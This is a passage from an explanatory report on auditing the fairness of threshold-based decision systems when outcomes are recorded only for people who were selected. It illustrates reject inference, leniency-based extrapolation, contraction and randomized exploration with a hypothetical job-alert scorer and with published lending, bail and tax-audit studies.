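In one popular shortcut, the lender fits a model to accepted applicants, uses it to label the rejected ones and then refits it to everyone. In the running example, a straight line would label 400, 300 and 200 members of each group as responders at the three scores below the cutoff. Refitting the line to all six scores leaves it unchanged. But if the auditor treats the invented labels as data, the margin of error at 0.4 shrinks from about 5 points to about 1, even though the labels add no new information.

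Lenders can also mistake a model's predictions about rejected applicants for evidence that the rejections were right. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a credit score for small businesses in Malaysia, developed on approved borrowers and then applied to 264 rejected applicants. The score rated none of them as low risk, which the paper takes as a sign that the rejections had a real basis in credit risk. This does suggest that the model and the lender used similar criteria. But there is no repayment record for any of the 264, so this test could not have shown that the model was wrong. InstaJob's scores would likewise appear to confirm that everyone below its cutoff was a poor prospect, in both the equal and the unequal case.

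Tests against real outcomes have not been encouraging. According to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), Crook and Banasik found in 2004 that a correction for selection worked only under narrow conditions.

Lending data can also have a gap as complete as InstaJob's. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) reports that 180,903 applications to the online lender LendingClub in 2012, or 46%, had a credit score below 660, and none led to a loan. A model of LendingClub's borrowers can predict a repayment rate for these applicants only by extending the pattern among borrowers to a range of scores with no borrowers.

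Added information can help a great deal if the lender chooses it well. In an experiment on loans with known repayments, Mansouri hid some of the outcomes and calculated bounds on how large a model's worst errors could be. Revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes, chosen for how much they would narrow the bounds, removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty in the bounds, compared with 16% for the same share chosen at random. The bounds require overlap, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a strict cutoff.

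### Filling in labels to measure fairness

Fairness researchers use a similar approach, which they call imputation, when they put predictions in place of missing responses. Valdrighi and colleagues give conditions under which the result can be trusted. To guarantee that the true gap between groups in response rates is at most 5 points, it is enough that

- the gap calculated with the filled-in labels is at most 2.5 points
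- the distortion from prediction errors, meaning the difference between the groups in untreated share times average error, is also at most 2.5 points

In the unequal case, labels filled in from a straight line meet the first condition but fail the second, because they contain the same 7.5-point error as InstaJob's own scores. An auditor can't calculate that error from the records.

The researchers estimated the prediction error from accepted people, giving more weight to those who resemble the rejected ones. This requires overlap, meaning that some people similar to the rejected ones must have been accepted. They built this estimate into SELLF, a learning algorithm that trains a decision rule and a label predictor together and encourages the rule to accept some uncertain cases. They tested SELLF in three simulations based on real data, in which decisions also change people's later prospects.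 For example, a borrower who repays gets a higher credit score. They aimed for a gap of at most 0.05.

| Simulation and measure | Rule that ignores fairness | Fairness rule that sees all labels | SELLF | SELLF, rejecting anyone with under a 25% chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, true positive rate | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Bail, accuracy | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| School program, share who pass an exam | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

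In the lending simulation, three existing fairness methods that used only accepted people's labels left gaps of 0.30 to 0.41. SELLF left a smaller gap but made less money. Starting with 1,000 units, it ended with an average of 1,246, compared with 1,625 for the rule that ignored fairness.

The last column is the most relevant to a strict cutoff, because this version of SELLF never accepts the least promising people. It still did well in two of the three simulations. But it kept making random decisions about everyone else, and earlier rules in its training may have accepted people whom the final rule rejected. InstaJob's cutoff provides neither kind of data.

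Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, address the related task of predicting how well a model will work in a new place when the original data have labels for only some people. Their method combines a model of the expected prediction error with weights that correct for who got a label and for how the two populations differ. It assumes that labels are missing at random and that everyone in the original population has some chance of getting one. It also assumes that the outcome depends on the recorded features in the same way in both places, and that the two populations overlap enough that no weight becomes extreme. Whether everyone has some chance of a label can be partly tested with data. Ulichney and Coston note that data can't be used to directly test whether labels are missing at random or whether the outcome depends on the features in the same way in both places.

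They tested the method on records from American intensive care units. In one experiment they simulated the outcomes, so they knew the true values, and made labels scarcer for older patients, who were also at higher risk. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated its error at three others with different mixes of patients. Their method had the least bias at all three. Methods that corrected only for the missing labels or only for the change of hospital could give estimates far from the true error.

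They also used real laboratory results, which exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. At two of the hospitals, correcting only for missing labels gave a significantly lower estimate of the model's error for BNP, a marker of heart trouble, than their method did. There are no results for patients whose doctors didn't order the test, so this comparison can't show which estimate was closer to the truth.

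In further simulations, Ulichney and Coston broke their assumptions one at a time. When an unrecorded factor affected both the outcome and who got a label, every method became more biased as the factor grew stronger. The same happened when the outcome depended on the features differently in the new place, as it would if B's low scorers responded to alerts more readily than the pattern above the cutoff suggests. Their method stayed unbiased when labels became rare at one end of a feature's range. But InstaJob has no labels below its cutoff, so the weights can't help and the error model has to extrapolate from the candidates who got an alert.

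## Using changed cutoffs and differences between decision makers

Candidates with low scores sometimes get the treatment. A company may have tried a lower cutoff last year, or a lenient judge may release defendants whom most judges would detain. Records of these cases include outcomes under treatment for people whom the usual rule would exclude.

### A week with a lower cutoff

Suppose LinkedIn ran InstaJob with a cutoff of 0.4 for one week, with 1,000 candidates per group at each score. Among candidates who scored 0.4, 400 members of group A apply. In group B, 400 apply in the equal case and 500 in the unequal case. The records now differ between the two cases, so the auditor can see the 10-point gap in the unequal case.

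Nobody with a score of 0.3 or 0.2 got an alert, so the week gives no response rates there, but it does narrow the bounds. Under monotonicity and L = 1, the auditor has these figures in the unequal case:

| Score | Group A | Group B | Possible B-minus-A gap | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.3 | 0.20 |

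Before that week, the bounds on the true positive rate under the usual cutoff were 54.5% to 66.7% for both groups. They are now 60% to 66.7% for A and 54.5% to 60% for B, so B's rate is either equal to A's or up to 12 points lower.

The lower cutoff has to stay in place long enough to produce a useful sample. With 1,000 candidates per group at 0.4, the margin of error for the gap is about 4 points. With 100 per group, the auditor would have only a 30% chance of detecting a 10-point gap.

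### Whether the periods are comparable

The auditor also needs candidates who scored 0.4 that week to be like those who score 0.4 in other weeks. If a large employer of group B's members had just announced layoffs, B's 50% response rate might reflect the layoffs rather than an error in the scores.

Candidates at 0.5 and above provide a check, because they get alerts under both cutoffs. Within each group, their response rates should be the same in both periods if only the cutoff changed. Suppose B's rate at 0.5 was 60% during the special week instead of the usual 50%. Subtracting 10 points from B's rate at 0.4 would lower it to 40%, the same as A's, but this correction is valid only if the week's events raised B's response rate by the same number of points at both scores.

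The lower cutoff also raises the number of alerts from 6,000 to 8,000. If the extra competition discourages candidates, response rates at 0.5 and above will probably fall too, so the same check could detect this effect.

Retraining is another danger because it can change which candidates get a given score. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a cycle in which a decision maker publishes a model, observes outcomes only for people who score at or above a threshold, and uses those outcomes to evaluate the next model. In the unequal case, a model retrained on the special week's data might give a score of 0.5 to members of B who previously scored 0.4. The old responses would then show an error that the current model no longer makes.

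To audit the current model, the auditor can run it on past candidates' stored data and group the candidates by their new scores. This works only if the company kept each candidate's data as it was at the time of the decision.

### Different cutoffs in different places

Places can have different cutoffs at the same time, which lets us compare places instead of different weeks. *Safe Policy Learning under Regression Discontinuity Designs with Multiple Cutoffs* (Zhang, Ben-Michael and Imai, 2026) uses such differences to choose better cutoffs. Suppose three regions have cutoffs of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. To estimate how candidates in the 0.5 region who score 0.45 would respond to treatment, the paper's main method uses the 0.4 region, which has the closest cutoff among the regions that treat people at that score. At 0.35, it uses the 0.3 region. No region treats anyone who scores below 0.3, so the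 method leaves those decisions unchanged.

People in different regions may respond differently at the same score. Let c be the higher of two regions' cutoffs, and let d(s) be the response rate in the region with that cutoff minus the rate in the other region, at score s. The auditor can observe d at and above c, where both regions treat people. Below c, the method assumes that

d(c) − λ × (c − s) ≤ d(s) ≤ d(c) + λ × (c − s)

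λ limits how fast the difference between the regions can change. This limit is often more plausible than one on how fast the response rates themselves change, because the two regions' curves can rise steeply or bend as long as they do so together. If λ is zero, the difference is constant, as an earlier method by Matias Cattaneo and others assumes.

In an audit, the places could be two cities, North with a cutoff of 0.4 and South with a cutoff of 0.5. Suppose that at a score of 0.5, both groups respond at 53% in North and 50% in South. At 0.4, A responds at 43% and B at 53% in North. If the cities also differed by 3 points at 0.4, the rates in South would be 40% for A and 50% for B. With λ = 0.2, each rate could be 2 points higher or lower, so the gap in South is between 6 and 14 points. This range depends on an assumption about how the cities differ but requires none about how A compares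 with B.

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to ACCES, a loan program for low-income students in Colombia. Students qualified if they ranked high enough on a national exam, and in 2010 each department, or region, had its own cutoff. The data cover 11,635 applicants in 23 departments. The researchers estimated a λ for each pair of departments from the scores at which both made the same decision.

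| Cutoffs | Share who enroll in higher education | Eligible applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Existing | 79.44% | 8,971 |
| New, no limit on numbers | at least 80.14% | 9,260 |
| New, no more eligible than before | at least 79.74% | 8,971 |

The new cutoffs would lead to at least 82 more enrollments, or 34 if the number of eligible applicants couldn't rise. Nobody has tried these cutoffs, so both figures are estimates of the worst case. They also depend on λ, which the data can't confirm in the range where the method uses it. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied every λ by up to four, the gains gradually shrank and the new cutoffs moved back toward the old ones.

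The method protects the average for the whole population, so some departments can lose. In the version with no increase in eligible applicants, the largest cuts were in Huila, Sucre and Putumayo, where higher-education coverage was 12% to 26%. Two of the three largest increases were in Santander and Quindío, where coverage was about 50%. The pattern isn't consistent, because the largest increase went to Cauca, which had low coverage, but someone auditing for fairness would still want to look at it.

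### Different cutoffs for protected groups

The assumption is much harder to defend if the audit compares the groups that have different cutoffs. Suppose LinkedIn had notified members of A at scores of 0.4 and above but members of B only at 0.5 and above. The records would show that members of A with a score of 0.4 respond 40% of the time. Both groups respond at the same rate at 0.5, so assuming a constant difference implies that members of B with a score of 0.4 would also respond 40% of the time, which is wrong in the unequal case.

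Here the auditor wants to find out how the groups differ at equal scores, so assuming that this difference stays the same below B's cutoff assumes the answer. A positive λ weakens the assumption but doesn't solve the problem. The bounds include the true gap of 10 points only if λ is at least 1, and with λ = 1 the possible gap at 0.4 runs from −10 to 10 points. The auditor already had those bounds from a single cutoff, under monotonicity and L = 1.

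### Judges who release different shares of defendants

Human decision makers can provide variation without a formal cutoff. Arnold and colleagues used differences between New York City's bail judges to audit an algorithm that predicts pretrial misconduct, which is when a released defendant misses a court date or is arrested again. They trained the algorithm on released defendants, without using race, and set it to recommend release for 73% of all defendants, the city's actual release rate.

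Their measure of discrimination, Δ, compares how often the algorithm recommends release for white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct:

Δ = (1 − μ̄) × (gap among those who would behave) + μ̄ × (gap among those who would not)

Each gap is the white rate minus the Black rate, and μ̄ is the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct if released.

Nobody knows which detained defendants would have behaved, but the formula needs only totals for each race. Let R be the share of defendants whom the algorithm recommends releasing, μ the share who would commit misconduct if released, and ρ the share who are in both categories. Then the algorithm recommends release for

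- ρ / μ of those who would commit misconduct
- (R − ρ) / (1 − μ) of those who would behave

The algorithm makes a recommendation for everyone, so R is always recorded. That leaves four numbers, μ and ρ for each race, which statisticians call moments.

If a judge released everyone and saw a typical mix of defendants, that judge's cases would reveal all four. No such judge exists, but New York's courts assign judges to shifts by a rotating calendar, so judges at the same court and time see comparable defendants. For each of 268 judges, Arnold and colleagues calculated the release rate by race and the misconduct rate among those released. They plotted the misconduct rate against the release rate, fitted a curve and extended it to a release rate of 100%, where it gives μ. The same procedure gives ρ.

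The table shows their estimates of μ and ρ, along with the rates that follow from them.

| Share of defendants | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct if released (μ) | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Would commit misconduct, and algorithm recommends release (ρ) | 22.6% | 21.3% |
| Algorithm recommends release (R) | about 78% | about 68% |
| Algorithm recommends release, among those who would commit misconduct | 65% | 49% |
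| Algorithm recommends release, among those who would behave | 85% | 83% |

Weighting the two gaps by how common each kind of defendant is gives a Δ of about 8 percentage points. Arnold and colleagues report that this accounts for 77% of the observed 10.4-point gap in recommendations. The published version gives the unrounded gap, 7.9 points, and puts the share at 76%. A simpler regression model had a gap of 6.7 points.

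Most of the disparity is among defendants who would commit misconduct. Moritz Hardt and colleagues' "equal opportunity" measure covers only those who would not, and the gap in that group was not distinguishable from zero.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

This method still extends a curve beyond the data, but not far, because some judges release at least 85% of defendants. Arnold and colleagues tried three kinds of curve. The estimated misconduct rate for Black defendants ranged from 39.4% to 43.6%, while Δ stayed between 7.9 and 8.6 points.

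Even without a curve, a lenient judge's records can bound the misconduct rate. If a judge releases 85% of Black defendants and 40% of those released commit misconduct, the rate for all Black defendants if released would be between 34%, if none of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, and 49%, if all of them would have.

The method also assumes that judges affect misconduct only through the decision to release, and that defendants are assigned to judges as good as randomly. Defendants' characteristics had little relation to how lenient their judge was, which supports the second assumption.

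When the researchers used only released defendants, their estimate of Δ was 1.2 points lower, so missing outcomes had little effect on the estimate in this case. It probably helped that judges had released nearly three-quarters of defendants, including many whom the algorithm would have detained. InstaJob's records contain no such disagreements, because its own cutoff determined whose outcomes were recorded.

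An 8-point gap also doesn't show that the algorithm's scores are wrong, because Δ, like equalized odds, can differ from zero even if every score is accurate. The estimates imply that about 29% of the white defendants and 31% of the Black defendants whom the algorithm would release would commit misconduct. An outcome test on those averages would suggest, if anything, that the algorithm was stricter with white defendants. Yu and Saint-Jacques's definition of fairness instead requires comparing the groups at equal scores.

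### Building a fairer algorithm

*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2025) uses the same variation between judges to change algorithms that add up weighted inputs, such as earlier convictions. If an input differs by race among people with the same misconduct potential, it adds that difference, multiplied by its weight, to the racial gap in risk scores. For example, if Black defendants are 10 percentage points more likely to have a felony conviction at equal misconduct potential, and a conviction adds 0.05 to the risk score, this input widens the gap by 0.005, or half a percentage point.

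The researchers subtract each of these differences from the input and refit the algorithm. To estimate the differences, they need misconduct rates for all defendants, which they again get by extrapolating across judges.

A conventional algorithm gave Black defendants risk scores that were 2.5 percentage points, or 8%, higher than those of white defendants with the same misconduct potential. The new algorithm removed this gap and reduced the mean squared prediction error by 12.1%, which Arnold and colleagues call a rare "free lunch". The accuracy gain came from correcting for missing outcomes, which alone reduced the error by about 12.5% but left the gap almost unchanged. Adjusting the inputs then closed the gap and slightly reduced accuracy. This adjustment uses race explicitly, and the researchers say its legal standing in the United States is unclear.

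### When differences between decision makers are informative

Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, treat the choice of decision maker as an instrument, a factor that changes who gets the treatment but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. It has to meet three conditions:

- Decision makers differ in whom they treat, even among people with the same recorded features.
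- Who gets which decision maker is unrelated to unrecorded traits and to the outcome.
- The decision maker affects the recorded outcome only through the decision.

Even then, the records usually don't determine a single answer. Suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge see comparable defendants with the same recorded features. The strict judge releases 60%, and 15% of all the judge's defendants commit misconduct after release. The lenient judge releases 80%, and 23% do. The extra 20% released therefore account for the extra 8% who commit misconduct, so the misconduct rate among those extra defendants is 40%.

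To get a single answer for all these defendants, Chen and colleagues must also assume that the unrecorded traits that affect how much the choice of judge matters are uncorrelated with misconduct. In this example, the assumption implies that the overall misconduct rate is the same 40%. The 20% of defendants whom even the lenient judge detains would then have to commit misconduct at a rate of 85%. Chen and colleagues consider the assumption too strong for many settings, so they also derive bounds that don't require it. Here, the lenient judge's records alone put the overall rate between 23% and 43%.

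The 40% describes the people on whom the judges disagree only if the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would release. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) checks a similar assumption for screeners who choose job applicants to interview. Applicants with a more lenient screener were more likely to get an interview, and the effect was similar across demographic and educational groups. Arnold and colleagues don't need this assumption, because they extrapolate to a judge who releases everyone.

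### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced contraction, a method for comparing a predictive model with human decision makers without estimating missing outcomes. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 270 of them commit misconduct. A stricter judge with a comparable caseload releases 800 of 1,000, and 230 commit misconduct. To compare a model with the stricter judge, an analyst uses it to rank the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by risk and counts the riskiest 100 as detained. If 60 of those 100 committed misconduct, 210 cases remain among the other 800, so the model does better than the stricter judge at the same release rate.

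Every outcome in this calculation is on record because the model can only add detentions to those the lenient judge ordered. It cannot release any of the 100 people whom that judge detained, so the comparison provides no evidence of how they would have behaved if released. The result also depends on how many cases the most lenient judge handled.

An auditor could apply the same idea to the week in which InstaJob's cutoff was 0.4, and count how many applications would have come from any 6,000 of the 8,000 people who got alerts. But contraction compares performance, which can be the same for a fair rule and an unfair one. In the unequal case, InstaJob's usual cutoff selects 6,000 people who send 3,600 applications. A rule that replaced some of A's members at 0.5 with B's members at 0.4 would also get 3,600, because both sets of people respond at 50%. To find the unfairness, the auditor has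 to compare response rates at equal scores.

### What a platform might have

A single automated cutoff offers none of this variation, like a court with one judge who always decides the same way. A platform's history may still contain exceptions, but each is usable only if it passes a test.

| Source | What it can show | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier, lower cutoff | Treated responses between the two cutoffs | Within each group, candidates above both cutoffs respond at the same rates in both periods |
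| Past model version | Treated responses of some people whom the current model scores below the cutoff | At the same current score, people whom the old model chose would respond like those it did not choose |
| Capacity limit | Treated responses below the usual cutoff, if spare capacity lowers it | Spare capacity is unrelated to how keen candidates are |
| Outage | Treated responses below the cutoff, if the fault sends extra alerts | The fault affects people regardless of how they would respond, and doesn't interfere with applying |
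| Manual override | Treated responses of people whom staff added | Staff who override at different rates handle comparable candidates |

Records from past model versions can give the wrong response rate because the old model didn't select people at random, even though companies replace models often and so may have many such records. In an earlier version of the running example, 70% of past applicants in group B respond to an alert and 20% of the others do. In the equal case, 40% of B's members at a score of 0.4 are past applicants, so the true response rate is 40%. If the old model sent alerts only to the past applicants among them, the recorded response rate would be 70%. Adjusting for past applications wouldn't help, because the old model never notified anyone at that score who had not applied before.

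The auditor needs Y(1) below the cutoff, but outages and capacity limits often reveal Y(0) above it instead. This happens when a fault stops all alerts for an afternoon, or when a daily limit only takes alerts away from people who would normally get them. Spare capacity is more useful because it can extend alerts to people below the cutoff, but it may come on quiet days when few people are looking for jobs.

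Manual overrides produce treated responses below the cutoff, but staff presumably add a candidate because they see something promising that the score missed. Those candidates would probably respond more often than others with the same score. If the platform assigned candidates to staff at random, an auditor could try Arnold and colleagues' extrapolation. In New York, the curve had to extend from about 85% to 100%. If the most generous employee adds 5% of the low-scoring candidates, the curve would have to extend from 5% to 100%, and the answer would depend almost entirely on its shape.

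## Treating some candidates below the cutoff at random

A platform can learn how low-scoring candidates respond by sending alerts to a few of them at random and recording what they do. It doesn't have to wait for an outage or find an old cutoff. Because the platform picks the recipients at random, they differ only by chance from everyone else with the same score.

### How the experiment works

The auditor chooses one or more score bins below the cutoff and gives every candidate in them a small, known probability of an alert. For each candidate, including those who get no alert, the platform records the group, the score, the probability and whether the alert went out. The auditor then compares the groups' response rates among the recipients in each bin.

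Suppose LinkedIn kept InstaJob's cutoff at 0.5 but also sent alerts to a random 10% of candidates who scored 0.4, which is 100 people in each group. About 40 of the 100 in group A would apply. In group B, about 40 would apply in the equal case and about 50 in the unequal case.

This comparison needs no assumption about the shape of the response curve, because it uses no responses from 0.5 or above. The auditor generalizes only from the 100 recipients to the other 900 candidates in their bin, which is justified because the recipients were chosen by lottery. The lottery doesn't justify generalizing to a score of 0.3, so if nobody with that score gets an alert, the auditor must again rely on bounds and fitted curves.

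Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, call a decision rule "exploring" if it gives every kind of candidate some chance of acceptance. They note that the rule need not be random, since accepting every tenth applicant would also work. Accepting every tenth applicant is safe only if the order in which people apply is unrelated to how they respond.

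### When the probabilities vary

A platform may want to give some low-scoring candidates better odds than others. The auditor then has to weight the responses. Let p be a candidate's probability of an alert, T be 1 for those who get one and 0 for the rest, and Y be the recorded response. For a bin with N candidates from one group, the estimated treated response rate is

(1 / N) × the sum of T × Y / p over all N candidates

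Inverse probability weighting fails under a strict cutoff but works when every candidate has some chance of an alert. The formula, called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, counts each candidate who responds to an alert as 1/p, where p is that candidate's probability of getting one, and counts everyone else as zero. A candidate who would respond if alerted contributes 1 on average, and a candidate who wouldn't always contributes zero. The sum over a bin therefore equals, on average, the number of candidates in it who would respond.

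In the version of the unequal case where 600 of B's 1,000 members at 0.4 are past applicants, past applicants respond at 70% and the others at 20%. If past applicants have a 20% chance of an alert and the others a 5% chance, 120 past applicants get alerts and send 84 applications, and 20 of the others get alerts and send 4. The plain average is 88 / 140, or 63%. The weighted estimate is (84 / 0.2 + 4 / 0.05) / 1,000, or 50%, which is correct.

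If some candidates at every score below the cutoff get alerts at random, the auditor can also estimate the true positive rate. Suppose that at each of the three scores below the cutoff, 100 of the 1,000 candidates in each group get alerts. In the unequal case, the auditor would estimate that about 1,350 of B's candidates below the cutoff would respond to an alert, give or take 170. B's true positive rate would be between 54% and 60%, and A's between 63% and 71%. These 600 alerts are enough to show that the groups' rates differ, although the 200 at a score of 0.4 would probably not be enough on their own.

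In *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines*, Microsoft researchers Li, Chen and colleagues (2014) tested the weighted method on the part of a live search engine that corrects misspelled queries. For a small share of users during a week in late 2013, the engine always used its top-scoring correction and added lower-scoring ones at random. Corrections that scored closer to the top one were more likely to be added, and the researchers kept these chances between 10% and 90%. From about 15 million page views, they estimated how a different selection rule would perform, then compared the estimates with that rule's actual results over the same week. The weighted estimates closely matched those results, while estimates that ignored the probabilities were much further off.

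Very small probabilities make the weighted estimate noisy, because a single response from someone with a 1% chance counts as 100. Li and colleagues therefore recommend a minimum probability. Errors in the logged probabilities can also distort the estimate. If a candidate's chance was logged as 0.01 but was really 0.02, their response counts twice as much as it should. One of the researchers' checks compares the number of times the system took an action with the number expected from the logged probabilities. Another gives each case a value of 1/p if the system took the action and 1/(1 − p) if it didn't, where p is the logged probability of the action. The average of these values should be close to 2. The researchers used these checks to find mistakes in earlier versions of their data.

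### Sample size and cost

To have an 80% chance of telling 0.40 from 0.50 at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs this many recipients in each group:

2.8² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 385

If InstaJob scores 1,000 candidates per group at 0.4 each week and sends alerts to a random 10% of them, it needs about four weeks to reach 400 recipients per group. Many notifications get far fewer responses than this example assumes. Distinguishing a 4% response rate from a 5% one takes about 6,700 recipients per group.

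The number of applications lost depends on where the alerts come from. Suppose LinkedIn keeps the total number of alerts fixed and moves some from random candidates at 0.5 to candidates at 0.4. In the equal case, 385 people at 0.5 would have sent about 192 applications, while 385 people at 0.4 send 154. That is a loss of 38.5 applications per group, or 77 in all, which is about 2% of the 3,600 that notified candidates send in a week. Applications sent without an alert don't change this figure, because each group sends them at the same rate at both scores.

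In the unequal case, 50% of B's members respond at each score, so moving their alerts from one score to the other loses no responses. The experiment then loses half as many responses as in the equal case.

Treating candidates further below the cutoff increases the loss. The table gives the loss if the scores are correct, for an auditor who wants to detect an underrating of 10 points.

| Score | Response rates to tell apart | Recipients per group | Applications lost |
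|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 and 0.50 | 385 | 77 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 and 0.40 | 354 | 142 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 and 0.30 | 291 | 175 |

If LinkedIn instead sent the 770 alerts at 0.4 on top of the usual ones, it would lose no applications and gain about 250, but people would ignore 462 of the extra alerts.

### Withholding alerts above the cutoff

Companies often run a different experiment, withholding messages at random from people who would normally get them. Like an outage that stops alerts, this shows how people above the cutoff respond without a message, but not how people below it would respond to one. If LinkedIn withheld alerts from 100 members of each group at a score of 0.5, about 10 members of A and 5 members of B would apply anyway, in both the equal and the unequal case.

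The order of the steps matters a great deal, as Instagram's experiment with its daily digest of stories shows. Meta explained in 2022 that an earlier system predicted the chance that a user would click on the digest notification and dropped the notification if that chance was too low. In the experiment, Instagram dropped each notification that was "eligible to send" with 50% probability. Meta used the results to train a model of how much a notification raises a user's activity.

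If Instagram applied the click-rate cutoff before the lottery, low-scoring notifications never went out, and the experiment has the limitation just described. If the lottery replaced the cutoff, half of the low-scoring notifications went out, and the data include responses to sent notifications at every score. Meta doesn't say which happened, so the 50% figure alone can't show that Instagram has the data for a fairness test below the cutoff.

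The order is clearer in Spotify's *Experimenting with Machine Learning to Target In-App Messaging*. Spotify was already withholding in-app messages from a random group of users when it began work on a model to decide who should get them. It now uses the model to exclude people who are not predicted to benefit, but the older data should include responses from similar people who received messages. By contrast, *Stageboost* (2026) describes an eBay experiment that randomly selected notes, such as how many shoppers have an item in their carts, only from those that had already qualified for the page.

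### Lotteries at Twitter and in newer systems

Twitter's notification system ranked the available posts for each user and normally sent the top one. For a small share of requests, it sent a random one instead, a method called ε-greedy exploration. Yue, Xie and colleagues (2022) report in *Learning to Rank for Push Notifications Using Pairwise Expected Regret* that these random notifications made up about 14% of their training data, but they had removed some of the ordinary notifications, so the true share of requests was lower. Unlike Microsoft's scheme, which favored the more promising corrections, Twitter's random choice gave every available post the same chance.

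Twitter used its lottery to choose which post to send, not whether to send one. Such a lottery can still help an auditor if each score is for a user and an item together, as InstaJob's scores are, because some low-scoring pairs then get a notification. But Twitter also filtered out a chosen post if the user seemed too unlikely to open it. If the filter also applied to the random posts, it would have removed many of the responses an auditor needs.

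O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Should I send this notification?*, ran an experiment that comes closer to a test below the cutoff. For 33 days, they sent unfiltered notifications to a random group of Twitter users, subject only to the usual daily limit. These users received 16.8% more notifications than users with the ordinary filter, and their open rate was 12.0% lower. If the extra notifications didn't change how people responded to the rest, these figures imply that people opened the extra ones about a sixth as often as the usual ones.

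An auditor could have compared demographic groups within this experiment, but O'Brien and colleagues broke down the results only by how users had responded to earlier notifications. Their logs also left out notifications the system had decided not to send. They planned to start logging these and to try sending notifications at random.

Systems described in 2026 use more elaborate models, but any lotteries they use mostly decide what to send. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) reports a test of five push messages in which 10% of the traffic was assigned one of the five at random. Pinterest's *PinDCO* (2026) uses ε-greedy exploration to choose between versions of an ad. *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler, 2026) describes a system that chooses the content, timing and channel of marketing messages. It uses Thompson sampling, which picks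 each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. Unpromising options keep some chance of being picked, but that chance shrinks as evidence against them accumulates, so an auditor would need a log of the probabilities.

Some of the largest systems drop low-scoring notifications. On Douyin, which has more than a billion users, one software agent schedules the next decision and another decides whether to send. A third uses a fixed threshold to discard about 75% of requests before they reach the second. *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes training the system on more than six months of production logs, but describes no random sends below that threshold. Kuaishou, another video platform, also prunes low-ranked candidates, according to *Large-Scale Notification Dispatch with Bundle Treatments and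 Multi-Outcome Uplift Optimization*. The added complexity doesn't help a fairness audit, because responses below the threshold are still missing.

### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service has long run random tax audits, even though an audit is far more burdensome than an unneeded job alert. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of audit. Most target returns that look likely to underreport tax. A separate program examines about 15,000 randomly chosen returns a year, almost line by line. The agency uses only the random audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to train a model that selects returns for targeted audits.

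Henderson and colleagues used the random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate other ways of choosing returns to audit. When an algorithm always picked the returns with the highest predicted underpayment, its estimates of average underpayment across all taxpayers were substantially wrong. Choosing even a small share of returns at random greatly reduced the error, although it did not guarantee that the estimate was right on average.

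Their own method gives that guarantee. It sorts returns into bins by predicted risk, draws from the riskier bins more often and picks at random within each bin. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator then corrects for the unequal chances of selection. The method brought in about as much revenue as the alternatives, but its estimates were noisier.

Critics object that random audits burden people who have paid what they owe, and there has been political pressure to cut the program. But US law supports random audits, because it requires agencies to produce statistically sound estimates of improper payments. No comparable duty appears to have led LinkedIn to measure responses below its cutoff.

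### Loans granted at random

Lenders have more to lose, and few have tried it. The German lender Kreditech granted 1,967 small loans without using its credit score. According to *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), these borrowers defaulted 1.7 times as often as those Kreditech had accepted in the usual way.

The random group included people who would have passed the cutoff. Kreditech accepted 69% of its other applicants and rejected 31%. If the random group had the same mix, and those who would have been accepted anyway defaulted at the usual rate for accepted borrowers, the rest must have defaulted about 3.2 times as often. On these assumptions, Kreditech's score picked out riskier applicants on the whole. The experiment was also expensive. Neither fact shows whether the score was equally accurate for different groups.

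In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) also had a random sample of loans, which they used to test methods of reject inference. They found that tests on accepted applicants alone gave misleading results, and that reject inference improved credit scores only modestly. They know of only one other research group with similar data, so most results about rejected applicants have not been checked directly.

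### Limiting the exploration

Kilbertus and colleagues show that a lender that never accepts applicants below its cutoff may fail to learn a good lending rule. In their simulation, based on US credit scores, a new bank starts with a strict cutoff, learns from the borrowers it accepts and then sets a new rule. If the first cutoff is 650 or higher, the new rule is practically useless, however much data the bank collects. They also prove that some learning methods never recover from too strict a starting rule, because there are no errors to correct when the model makes no mistakes on accepted applicants.

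They don't recommend deciding every case at random, which for bail would mean releasing defendants "by a coin flip". One of their alternatives accepts everyone who looks good enough and gives each of the others a chance of acceptance that depends on their predicted outcome.

Another way to limit the harm is to accept no one who scores too far below the cutoff. Under the rule in *Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration* (2021), applicants between a lower bound and the cutoff have a small chance of acceptance, and applicants below the bound have no chance. Both the bound and the chance can change as data come in. *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2025) reports experiments in which this did less harm than exploring without a bound.

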